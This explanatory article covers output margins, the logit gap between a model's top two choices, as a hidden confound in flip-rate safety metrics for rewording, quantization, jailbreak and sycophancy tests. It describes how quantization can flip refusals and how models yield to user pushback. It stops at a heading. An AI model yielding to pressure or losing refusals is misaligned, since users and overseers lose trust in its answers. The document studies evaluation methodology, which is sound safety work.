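# Output margin as a hidden confound in perturbation-based safety metrics

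## What is an output margin, and which safety tests could it distort?

The output margin of a machine-learning model is the gap in score between its highest-scoring output and the runner-up. An image classifier that scores "cat" slightly ahead of "fox" for a photograph has a small margin on that photograph. In many safety tests, testers attack an image, reword a question, argue with a chatbot or overwrite part of a network's internal state, then count how often the original behaviour survives. They treat the count as a measure of properties such as robustness or successful forgetting. But an output with a small margin is easy to overturn, so the count may partly reflect how small the margins were before the test.

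### From logits to a margin

A classifier or a language model ends its computation with one raw score for each possible output. These scores are its logits. For an image classifier the possible outputs are class labels. For a language model they are tokens, the words and word fragments from which the model builds text one at a time. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

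$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of output *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. Softmax preserves order, so the output with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Many tests take that output as the model's choice. In ordinary use, chatbots often sample each token from the probabilities instead, so a close runner-up sometimes appears.

A model answering a three-option question might give options A, B and C logits of 5, 3 and 2. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 175.9, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model chooses A, and its output margin is the highest logit minus the second-highest, 5 − 3 = 2 logits.

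The margin is the difference between two logits, rather than the top logit alone, because a logit means nothing by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The margin also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities), because their shared softmax denominator cancels. In the example, −0.17 minus −2.17 is again 2, so A is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as B.

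### Other ways to measure a close call

Researchers use several scores to measure how strongly a model favours an output, and they loosely call them all "confidence". *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists the common ones. Their values for the three-option example are as follows.

| Score | Computation | Value for logits 5, 3, 2 | What the tester needs |
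|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | top logit minus runner-up logit | 2.00 | logits, or the log-probabilities of the top two outputs |
| Probability gap | top probability minus runner-up probability | 0.73 | the top two probabilities |
| Top probability | probability of the chosen output | 0.84 | one probability |
| Entropy | minus the sum of *p* ln *p* over all outputs | 0.52 | the full distribution, or an estimate from repeated answers |

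The scores usually agree on which cases are close, but they are not interchangeable. If C's logit rises from 2 to 3, the margin stays at 2 because the second-highest logit is unchanged, but the top probability falls to 0.79 and the entropy rises to 0.67. The scores also differ when a model is very sure. With two options, doubling the margin from 5 to 10 logits raises the probability gap only from 0.987 to 0.9999. Such compression is common in practice. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that 65 to 94 per cent of the scores were above 0.99 for the two models whose log-probabilities were available.

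Papers use "margin" for different quantities. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, the "top margin" of Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) is a probability gap, while in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, the "logit margin" of Kalita and Singh (2026) is the difference of logits defined above. A margin of 0.7 is a fairly clear lead as a probability gap but a narrow one as a logit difference.

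Answers longer than one token need a different score. The usual method adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens to get its log-likelihood, then divides by the answer's length, because longer answers collect more negative terms. The margin is then the difference between two answers' averages. Suppose one answer has two tokens and a total of −2.0, and another has four tokens and a total of −3.2. The short answer leads by 1.2 on totals, but the per-token scores are −1.0 and −0.8, so the long answer leads by 0.2 after normalisation. Normalising can therefore change which answer wins, as well as the size of the margin. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a real example of a close call between multi-token answers, from a question about the speed of waves or objects at depth. The reworded options "Their speed decreases" (correct) and "Their speed increases" scored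 −8.2 and −8.1, and the model chose the wrong one.

A score for the model's own text measures something different. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) averages the probability gap between the top two tokens at every position in a generated answer. This shows how close the top two tokens were, but not how much more probable the whole answer was than a rival answer.

Which of these margins a tester can use depends on access. A tester can compute a one-token logit margin without raw logits if the interface returns log-probabilities for the top few tokens, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes. But *The Score Granularity Gap* reports that seven of its nine models, and most commercial interfaces, withhold log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message indicating that they are unavailable for reasoning models.

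The remaining option is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, drew 100 answers per question from open models and 50 from GPT-5.4, and computed the entropy of the answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used 21 draws per item for closed frontier models. When all the answers to an item agree, its margin could still be either moderate or very large. Huang and Zhang note that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a 13 per cent chance of the other answer. If sampling follows the softmax probabilities, that corresponds to a margin of only 1.9 logits.

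### Perturbation, displacement, flip

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's input, weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output). A flip occurs when a perturbation changes the model's chosen output, and the flip rate is the share of test cases that flip.

Displacement is how far a perturbation moves the logits. Kalita and Singh calculate it by taking the change in each logit, squaring the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose a rewording turns the logits 5, 3 and 2 into 4.2, 4.5 and 2. The changes are −0.8, +1.5 and 0, so the displacement is the square root of 0.64 + 2.25, or 1.7. The second option now leads by 0.3, so the answer has flipped. A perturbation that raised every logit by 3 would have a large displacement but leave the margin unchanged. Partly for this reason, some studies record only the part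 of the displacement that reduces the top choice's lead, which Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) call the push in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In the example, the push is 2.3 logits, which is more than the starting lead of 2.

The size of a change to the input is a poor stand-in for either quantity. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, saving the images in the lossy JPEG format changed the pixels about half as much as brightening them did, but flipped 21.7 per cent of predictions, compared with 2.8 per cent for brightening.

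Comparing flip rates across studies also requires care, because researchers count different events. Dutta and colleagues, who perturbed weights by compressing language models, counted answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40 per cent. Guo and colleagues counted every changed answer, whether the original was right or wrong. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, started with questions that the model got right and counted those it then got wrong.

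### The tests at issue

In a test of adversarial robustness, an attacker searches for a change to an image, typically too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier mislabel it. To pass, the classifier must keep predicting the correct label. The margin is that label's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Milder versions of the test use blur, noise or a slight rotation instead of an attack.

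In rewording tests, testers rewrite a question without changing the task, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence or changing the grammar, and check whether the model still answers correctly. For multiple-choice questions with options A to D, Hu and colleagues subtract the highest logit among the wrong letters from the logit of the correct letter. They call this difference a "decision reserve" and warn against treating it as a separate measure of competence.

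A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Tests of jailbreak resistance usually report the attack success rate, the share of requests on which the attack works. Because the refusal must survive the attack, the relevant output margin is the refusal margin, the model's preference for refusing over complying. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimates this margin with the opposite sign, by subtracting the average score of a list of refusal words from the average score of a list of compliance words at each step of the reply. This requires the full logits or the log-probabilities of those particular words; a list of the top few tokens is not enough.

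In a *user pushback* test, a scripted user objects to the model's answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") or proposes a different one, and the test checks whether the model keeps its original answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when the model gives way merely to agree with the user. If the user names an alternative, the relevant margin is the original answer's lead over that alternative, which may not be the runner-up. For example, a model that almost chose B over A may still be very unlikely to switch to D when the user insists on it.

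Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain data. Testers then try to recover the forgotten answer by rewording the question, briefly retraining the model on related facts, or training a small classifier (a probe) to read the answer from the model's activations. The behaviour that must survive is not giving the answer, so the margin is how far the forgotten answer trails the model's top output. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) uses a related measure, the log-probability of the forgotten answer, and compares it with that of a model that never learned the fact.

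*Activation patching* is an experiment on a model's internals, used to find which parts cause a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, copies an activation from that run into a run on the other, and checks how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The behaviour being tested is the answer of the run that receives the copy, and the margin is that answer's lead over the other city, measured in logits. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend scoring the result by this logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the change in the difference and the share of predictions that flip, and only the share of flips depends on whether the patch erased the lead.

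### Equal disturbance, unequal flip rates

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, both answer the same 100 questions correctly. A tester rewords every question, and each rewording takes 1 logit off the correct answer's lead in both models. P had leads of less than 1 logit on 8 questions and Q on 30, so P's flip rate is 8 per cent and Q's is 30 per cent. Comparing these rates would make Q look nearly four times as sensitive to wording, although the rewordings reduced both models' leads equally. Neither model flips on the questions where both began with leads above 1 logit.

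Real models do differ this much in their leads. Yao and colleagues compared base models, fresh from training on raw text, with versions that had gone through the later training that makes an assistant. The later training multiplied the median lead by roughly two to twenty, depending on the model and the dataset, while accuracy on three of the four datasets moved by only a few points. Anyone who compares flip rates before and after such training is comparing models with very different amounts of lead to lose. (A larger lead does not guarantee fewer flips. If a model's logits all doubled, its margins would double, but so would its displacements, and every top choice would stay the same. What matters is the margin relative to the displacement.)

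Q still gave 30 wrong answers to reworded questions, and 30 per cent is the right number for someone who only wants to know how often Q will fail on rewordings like these. But the number alone doesn't show that Q handles changes of wording worse than P does, because Q's answers may just have had smaller margins. That is a different fault and may call for a different repair. Whether the margin is a confounder that distorts the comparison or part of what the test should measure depends on what claim the flip rate is used to support.

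## Why does a small margin make a flip more likely?

A perturbation flips an output when it makes another output's logit overtake the original's, so it has to move the logits far enough to close the margin between the two. A smaller margin takes less movement to close. Kalita and Singh showed that, for any classifier and any perturbation, a flip can occur only if the margin was at most √2 (about 1.41) times the displacement of the logits.

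### Proof of the flip inequality

Let $m$ be the margin, $z_t$ the logit of the top output and $z_r$ the logit of the rival that overtakes it. The perturbation changes these two logits by $d_t$ and $d_r$, and $D$ is the displacement over all the logits.

1. The top output starts at least $m$ ahead of every rival, so $z_t - z_r \ge m$.
2. After the flip, the rival scores at least as high as the old top output, so $z_r + d_r \ge z_t + d_t$. (A tie counts as a flip here.)
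3. Rearranging gives $d_r - d_t \ge z_t - z_r \ge m$. In other words, the rival's gain on the top output has to cover the margin.
4. The difference between two numbers is never larger than the sum of their sizes, so $m \le |d_r| + |d_t|$.
5. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2 = 2(a^2+b^2) - (a-b)^2$, which is at most $2(a^2+b^2)$. Taking square roots, $|d_r| + |d_t| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d_r^2+d_t^2}$.
6. $D$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, including these two, so $\sqrt{d_r^2+d_t^2} \le D$.

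Steps 4 to 6 together give the result:

$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,D$$

The rewording that changed the logits from 5, 3 and 2 to 4.2, 4.5 and 2 had a displacement of 1.7, so it could overturn a margin of up to √2 × 1.7 ≈ 2.4. The actual margin was 2. The constant √2 cannot be made smaller, because a perturbation that lowers the top logit by 1, raises the runner-up by 1 and leaves the rest alone has a displacement of √2 and cancels a margin of exactly 2.

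The inequality is necessary for a flip but not sufficient. An output with a margin of 0.1 can stay on top after a displacement of 10 if most of the movement raises its own logit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of language models run at different numerical precisions, shows that a flip occurs exactly when some rival gains more on the top output than it trailed by. It also reports that the error built up inside the network's layers did not predict flips, and that the margin was the dominant factor.

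A similar limit applies to studies that record probabilities instead of logits, using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proved that a flip requires the total variation to be at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. This is because the old winner's drop in probability and the new winner's rise must add up to at least the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the rewording example the gap was 0.73, so a flip needed a total variation of at least 0.36. The actual value was 0.44.

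### A no-flip certificate from unlabelled data

The inequality is awkward to use for predicting flips, because a tester learns the displacement only by running the perturbed input, which also shows whether the output flipped. Kalita and Singh avoid this problem by estimating the displacement from other inputs. They built their certificate for images and a set of six mild perturbations, such as blur and JPEG compression.

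1. Collect a calibration set of images like those the classifier will meet. The images need no labels.
2. Apply all six perturbations to each image, take the largest displacement and multiply it by √2. The inequality guarantees that an image with a margin above this number will not flip under any of the six.
3. Choose a tolerated failure rate β and set a threshold high up in the sorted list of these numbers. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest.
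4. Certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. This takes one run of the classifier, on the unperturbed image.

The probability that a new image gets a certificate and then flips is at most β. If this happens, the image's margin was above the threshold. Because the image flipped, its number from step 2 is at least as large as its margin, so that number is above the threshold too. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. Only 50 of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the probability that its number does is 50/1,001, or just under 5 per cent.

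The guarantee held in all 84 runs. At β = 0.05, 0.3 per cent of images in the worst run were both certified and flipped. But the certificate applied to only 23 per cent of images on average, and to 1.2 per cent for one family of networks on CIFAR-10. It applied to fewer than 1 per cent of corrupted images, and the guarantee no longer holds if the new images differ in kind from the calibration set.

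The 5 per cent is also a share of all images, so with 23 per cent certified, the guarantee alone would allow more than a fifth of the certified images to flip. In practice, about one in a thousand did. Certification doesn't use labels, so it shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

### Why the ratio of margin to displacement is what counts

Rescaling every logit, like the earlier doubling, changes the margin but not whether the answer flips, because the outputs keep their order. If the logits in the rewording example were half as large, the margin would fall from 2 to 1 and the top probability from 0.84 to 0.63. The displacement would also halve, to 0.85, so the ratio of margin to displacement would still be 1.18, and the answer would still flip. In terms of this ratio, the inequality is that a flip requires $m/D \le \sqrt{2}$.

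Developers routinely divide a model's logits by a number called the temperature, often to make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy. As Felicio points out, dividing the logits of an original model and its compressed copy by the same temperature leaves every flip between them unchanged.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, give an example of a model's confidence changing with little change in its decisions. They deleted six layers from Laya, a model that picks one of several named options. On the kinds of question Laya was trained for, only 0.9 per cent of its decisions changed. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 5.9 to 39.2 per cent. Dividing the logits by a single fitted temperature, which cannot change a decision, reduced the error to 3.6 per cent.

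### Margins under random noise

The inequality shows which flips are possible. Estimating how many will happen requires an assumption about how the perturbation moves margins. The simplest assumption is that it changes a margin from $m$ to $m + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of $s$. The output flips when $m + \varepsilon$ falls below zero, so

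$$P(\text{flip}) = P(\varepsilon < -m) = P\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{s} < -\frac{m}{s}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. As before, only a ratio matters, this time the margin divided by the spread of the noise.

| Margin, in multiples of *s* | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% |
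| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

Take two models that face identical noise with $s = 1$. Model A has half its items at a margin of 0.5 and half at 3. Model B has a tenth of its items at 0.5 and the rest at 3. Their expected flip rates are:

- Model A: 0.5 × 30.9% + 0.5 × 0.13% = 15.5%
- Model B: 0.1 × 30.9% + 0.9 × 0.13% = 3.2%

Model A flips almost five times as often under the same disturbance. As with models P and Q, the difference comes entirely from how many small-margin outputs each model had before the disturbance.

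Average margins would not reveal this reliably. Model A's average is 1.75. A third model with every item at exactly 1.75 would flip on only 4.0 per cent of them, about a quarter of Model A's rate. What drives the flip rate is the number of items close to zero, and for small perturbations Felicio derives a formula that makes this explicit:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{density of margins near zero}) \times (\text{average size of the change in margin})$$

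The flip rate is roughly half the density of items near zero margin, multiplied by the average size of the change in margin. The density is the share of items per logit of margin, and the half is there because only a change towards zero can cause a flip. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the average size of the change is about 0.8$s$. If 10 per cent of a model's items were spread evenly between 0 and 1 logit, and $s$ were small compared with 1, say 0.25, the flip rate would be about 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 per cent.

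### Testing the noise model on quantization

Quantization means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, at lower precision to save memory and computing time. Rounding a 16-bit weight to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights. Quantization is a good test of the noise model because its rounding errors, unlike an attacker's changes, are not aimed at particular test items.

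The errors do look random. Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. When the margin was small, the typical copy lowered it 50.4 per cent of the time and raised it the rest. For a given overall change in the output probabilities, the compression methods moved margins 91.5 to 100.5 per cent as much as random noise in the weights did. On each of five collections of text, the measured flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the rate predicted by the formula above.

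Dutta and colleagues reported these flips in 2024. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy moved by at most 2 percentage points even though up to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong, because switches in the two directions nearly cancelled. Margins helped to explain the cancellation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the gap between the top two probabilities on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were fewer but changed more often, and typically more than a third of those that changed became correct.

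Several studies from November 2026 show more precisely where flips occur. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested reward models, which score candidate answers so that developers can train a chatbot or pick its best draft. A reward model prefers the higher-scoring of two answers, and the margin is the difference between their scores. In one 1-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy only from 88.41 to 88.38 per cent, but it changed 119 of 2,985 preferences, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

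For each reward model, $s$ is the standard deviation of the change in margin, measured directly rather than fitted to the flips. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9 and 100 per cent of the flips had a margin below 2$s$. This roughly matches the noise model, which implies 98 per cent if items are evenly spread over small margins. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model in NF4, a common 4-bit format, this range held 98 per cent of the flips but only 25 per cent of the comparisons, so the flips were concentrated at small margins.

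The ratio of noise to margin also explains an apparent effect of model size. Under the same format, flip rates fell from 6.8 per cent in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.2 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. Between those two models, $s$ fell from 0.34 to 0.10 of the spread of the margins, and the share of comparisons within 2$s$ of zero fell from 25 to 7 per cent. Raw noise values cannot be compared across families because each architecture produces scores on its own scale.

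Shewale and colleagues found that a flip rate measured on one dataset was a poor guide to the rate on another. They compared a standard benchmark with a set of persuasive but wrong maths solutions, and using either dataset's flip rate to predict the other's gave an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Predictions from the margins and $s$ were off by 0.6 points when predicting in one direction between the datasets and 1.1 in the other. The Gaussian curve contributed little to this accuracy, since another curve fitted to the margins did about as well. When the old and new items came from the same dataset, measuring the flip rate on 200 problems was more accurate than using the noise model, with an error of 1.0 point against 2.4.

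Sorting questions by confidence shows the same concentration. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, put 31,275 questions to a 9-billion-parameter model that chooses from fixed options. The model's top probability was below 0.7 on 16.3 per cent of them. These questions accounted for all the flips under the gentlest 8-bit format and 86 per cent of the flips under the harshest 4-bit format. The flip rate under that 4-bit format was therefore about 24 per cent below 0.7 and 0.8 per cent above it. A top probability above 0.7 means a margin of at least 0.85 logits, because the runner-up can have a probability of at most 0.3. Harsher rounding also flipped more confident answers, with top probabilities of up to 0.97 under the harshest format, compared with 0.66 under the gentlest.

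Some decisions with small margins flip without any deliberate perturbation. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, restarting a server with identical settings changed up to 22 of 2,400 decisions, while the 4-bit formats changed 84 to 139. A perturbation's flip rate should therefore be compared with the flip rate from plain reruns.

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing strictly from left to right, provide a natural experiment. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure that fixes every token with a probability of at least 0.9, which guarantees a margin of at least 2.2 logits. If no position qualifies, the procedure fixes the most confident one anyway. In one model, LLaDA, these forced choices made up 16.5 per cent of the total but accounted for 97 per cent of the token flips that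 survived into the final text. Quantization flipped 6.0 per cent of the forced choices and 0.04 per cent of the others.

When a model's output flips because the margin is small, it usually switches to the second-ranked option, so quantization tends to repeat mistakes the model already made occasionally. In tests of AI agents that call software tools, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between failures before and after quantization, and only 0.18 per cent of failures were new.

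These flips can matter for safety. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that quantization switched up to 21 per cent of responses between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. They also found that the model's uncertainty strongly drove the switches. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies the Gaussian formula to refusals when developers round the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes. By that formula, a refusal with a margin above 1.65$s$ has less than a 5 per cent chance of flipping, and one with a margin below 0.67$s$ has more than a 25 per cent chance.

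### Where the noise model breaks down

A severe enough perturbation also flips confident answers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted image classifiers for use on phones and servers, in most cases with 8-bit quantization. Rane predicted in advance that small margins would identify the flipped images for every main conversion method, and scored the prediction by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped image had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the target was 0.85. On the ResNet 50 network, where conversion mostly preserved accuracy, the scores were 0.90 to 0.97. On two networks designed for efficiency, conversion cut accuracy by 2.6 to 84 percentage points and in one case flipped 98 per cent of decisions. The scores for these networks fell as low as 0.63.

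The Gaussian formula accounts for part of this. If $s$ rises from 1 to 10, the flip probability is 48 per cent at a margin of 0.5 and 38 per cent at a margin of 3. Model A would then flip on 43 per cent of items and Model B on 39 per cent, so the large difference between them almost disappears. With $s$ at 0.1, both would flip on almost no items. Differences in margin therefore produce a large difference in flip rate only when the perturbation is roughly the same size as the margins.

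But the formula never gives a flip probability above 50 per cent, because it includes only one rival and the noise is as likely to help the top output as to hurt it. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 rivals, and heavy noise will almost always push one of them above the original top output. In Felicio's tests, rounding weights to 2 bits flipped 94 to 100 per cent of decisions. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, treat the collapse of a model's computation as a separate failure mode from gradual signal loss.

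The formula's predictions can be wrong even for mild quantization. For the reward models of Shewale and colleagues, it overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations, typically by 20 to 45 per cent of the true value. They don't explain the excess, but one possible cause is that the noise is smaller for items with small margins than for those with large ones. If the spread in Model A were 0.6 for items at a margin of 0.5 and 1.28 for items at a margin of 3, the overall spread would still be 1 and the formula would still predict 15.5 per cent, but the true flip rate would be 10.6 per cent.

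The formula can also predict too few flips. The same researchers tested chatbots that judge which of two answers is better. For one 3-billion-parameter judge, the formula predicted that 23.6 per cent of verdicts would flip, but 37.6 per cent did. Judges flipped verdicts with margins of three to five times $s$, which would almost never happen if the noise were Gaussian.

Quantization can also shrink margins as well as add noise to them. In the LLaDA model, Xu and colleagues found that one method reduced the gap between the top two logits by 26 per cent, while the overall spread of the logits stayed the same. They attribute this to noise acting on thousands of possible tokens, which tends to raise the logit of at least one rival by chance. That cannot fully explain the shrinkage, because margins also shrank in some of the reward models, which compare only two answers. In Laya, by contrast,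 Khan and Tiwari found that margins moved by a fixed offset instead of shrinking.

Shrinking the margin can't cause a flip by itself, because a smaller positive margin is still positive, but it means that less noise is needed to cause one. Accounting for both shrinkage and an offset improved Shewale and colleagues' predictions in only 17 of 30 combinations. For Laya, a linear formula for the new margin predicted flip rates to within 1.1 percentage points when the weights were rounded, but the error reached 9 points when Khan and Tiwari instead deleted or thinned out parts of the network.

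An offset matters more when the perturbation is targeted, because an attacker, or a user who insists on a different answer, pushes the margin down on average. If the average push is $b$, the flip probability becomes $\Phi((b-m)/s)$. With $b$ and $s$ both equal to 1, an item at a margin of 0.5 flips 69 per cent of the time and an item at 3 flips 2.3 per cent of the time. Model A's flip rate rises to 36 per cent and Model B's to 9 per cent. Model A, which has more items with small margins, still looks much weaker, even though the push is the same on every item.

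## When is the margin a confounder, and when is it part of what should be measured?

In the last example, Model A flipped four times as often as Model B under the same push. Researchers could remove this difference by adjusting for the margin, that is, by comparing flip rates only among outputs with similar margins. Whether they should depends on why the margins differ and what they want to show. Adjustment makes the comparison fairer if A's items were harder, but if B is a copy of A with extra safety training, it hides what the training achieved.

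### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal diagrams show this difference. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) explains three basic patterns of arrows, with the middle variable playing a different role in each.

In a fork, such as *education ← intelligence → income*, the middle variable affects both of the others. Intelligence is a confounder here, so graduates could earn more than other people even if a degree had no effect on pay. Comparing people of equal intelligence would remove the distortion.

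In a chain, the middle variable is a mediator, because the effect passes through it. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated the chain *education → smoking → breast cancer* in *Not always towards the null*. Education lowered the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raised it by other routes. Overall, the risk was 2 percentage points higher for better-educated women. Adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points, because it removed the protective route. Adjusting for a mediator can shrink an effect, as many researchers expect, but it can also inflate or reverse one.

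In an inverted fork, both arrows point at the middle variable, which is a collider. Rohrer's example is *rigour → publication ← innovativeness*. Journals rarely publish studies that have neither quality, so the less rigorous published studies tend to be more innovative. Looking only at published work creates this association even if rigour and innovativeness are unrelated among all studies.

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) turned these ideas into a test called the back-door criterion. To estimate the effect of X on Y, researchers can safely adjust for a set of variables if X affects none of them and they block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. These "back-door" paths can link X and Y even when X has no effect on Y.

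### Harder items: the margin as a confounder

Suppose testers want to know whether formal rewordings flip more answers than casual ones. They take the formal rewordings from a university exam and an equal number of casual ones from a school quiz. The exam questions are harder, so the model's margins on them are smaller:

*style of rewording ← difficulty → margin → flip*

The margin passes Pearl's test here. The testers measure it before rewording anything, so the style cannot affect it, and it blocks the only back-door path. Pearl's adjustment formula then gives the flip rate that each style would produce on the same mixture of questions:

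$$P(\text{flip} \mid \text{set style}) = \sum_m P(\text{flip} \mid \text{style}, m)\,P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is the share of all questions that have margin $m$. Suppose 80 per cent of the exam questions and 20 per cent of the quiz questions have small margins, and both styles flip 30 per cent of answers with small margins and 2 per cent of the rest. The raw flip rates are 24.4 per cent for formal rewordings and 7.6 per cent for casual ones. Half of all questions have small margins, so the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 per cent for both styles, which shows that the difference in raw rates came entirely from difficulty.

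This result depends on the diagram being correct. If rewording also moves the logits further on harder questions, difficulty affects flips in another way, and adjusting for the margin leaves some bias. Some bias also remains if the margin is measured poorly, for example when it is roughly estimated from a few repeated answers.

### Safety training: the margin as a mediator

Now let Model A be a chatbot before safety training and Model B the same chatbot afterwards, with refusals as the outputs. The training has enlarged many of the refusal margins:

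*safety training → refusal margin → flip*

Under the random noise described earlier, the flip rate falls from 15.5 to 3.2 per cent, so the training prevents about four fifths of the flips. But at any given margin the two versions flip equally often, so a comparison at equal margins would find no benefit. That comparison breaks Pearl's rule against adjusting for anything the cause affects, because the training affects the margin.

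Adjusting for the margin can also make harmless training look harmful. Suppose the refusals have margins of 1 or 2 logits before training, with a noise spread of 1, and that training only doubles every logit. The margins become 2 or 4 and the spread becomes 2, so every refusal flips exactly as often as before. But if we compare refusals with the same raw margin of 2, the trained model looks seven times as fragile, because its refusals flip 15.9 per cent of the time and the untrained model's flip 2.3 per cent of the time.

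Matching on the margin can also pair different kinds of request. A request with a margin of 2 before training may be plain, while one with the same margin after training may be cleverly disguised. Training and disguise both affect the margin, so if disguise also makes an attack more effective, the margin is a collider as well as a mediator. Smit and colleagues show that adjusting for such a variable introduces two biases, which may or may not be in the same direction.

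### Failures in use: the margin as part of the answer

A hospital choosing a chatbot may want to know how often a change of wording would change the advice patients receive. It needs the rate itself, not the cause, so there is no confounding to remove. Adjusting for the margin would give the flip rate for a different mixture of margins, which is of no use to this hospital.

### Which quantity should a study report?

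The same test can yield an overall flip rate, a flip rate at equal margins and a measure of displacement. They support different claims.

| Quantity | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Overall flip rate | "This model changes 5 per cent of its answers under rewordings like these." | "Rewording moves this model's logits further than that model's." |
| Flip rate at equal margins | "These models differ in something besides their starting margins." | "This model will fail less often in use." |
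| Displacement | "This rewording moves the model's logits further than that one does." | "This rewording will flip more answers." |

The doubling example shows that the "something" in the middle row could be as trivial as the scale of the logits. Displacement can't serve as a proxy for the margin either. Kalita and Singh found a rank correlation of only −0.02 between the two in tests of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier.

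Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers should decide what quantity they are estimating before they compare attack success rates. They examine a study in which one jailbreak scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. For the higher score, the testers sampled 392 replies to each harmful request and judged the most promising one, whereas for the lower score they judged a single reply. Some of the gap could come from the extra attempts, so the scores do not show which jailbreak is better.

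Calling a flip rate "robustness" raises a question of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define as having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon. One form of evidence for validity, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls discriminant, is that a score relates as expected to scores for distinct properties. A stability score that only repeated the model's confidence would fail this test, and Kalita and Singh's came close to failing. They counted how many of six mild changes to an image left its label intact, and tested whether the count could identify misclassified images. Among predictions with a top probability of at least 0.9, the count's AUROC was 0.508, hardly better than chance, compared with 0.773 for the margin alone.

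### Three claims that a flip rate might support

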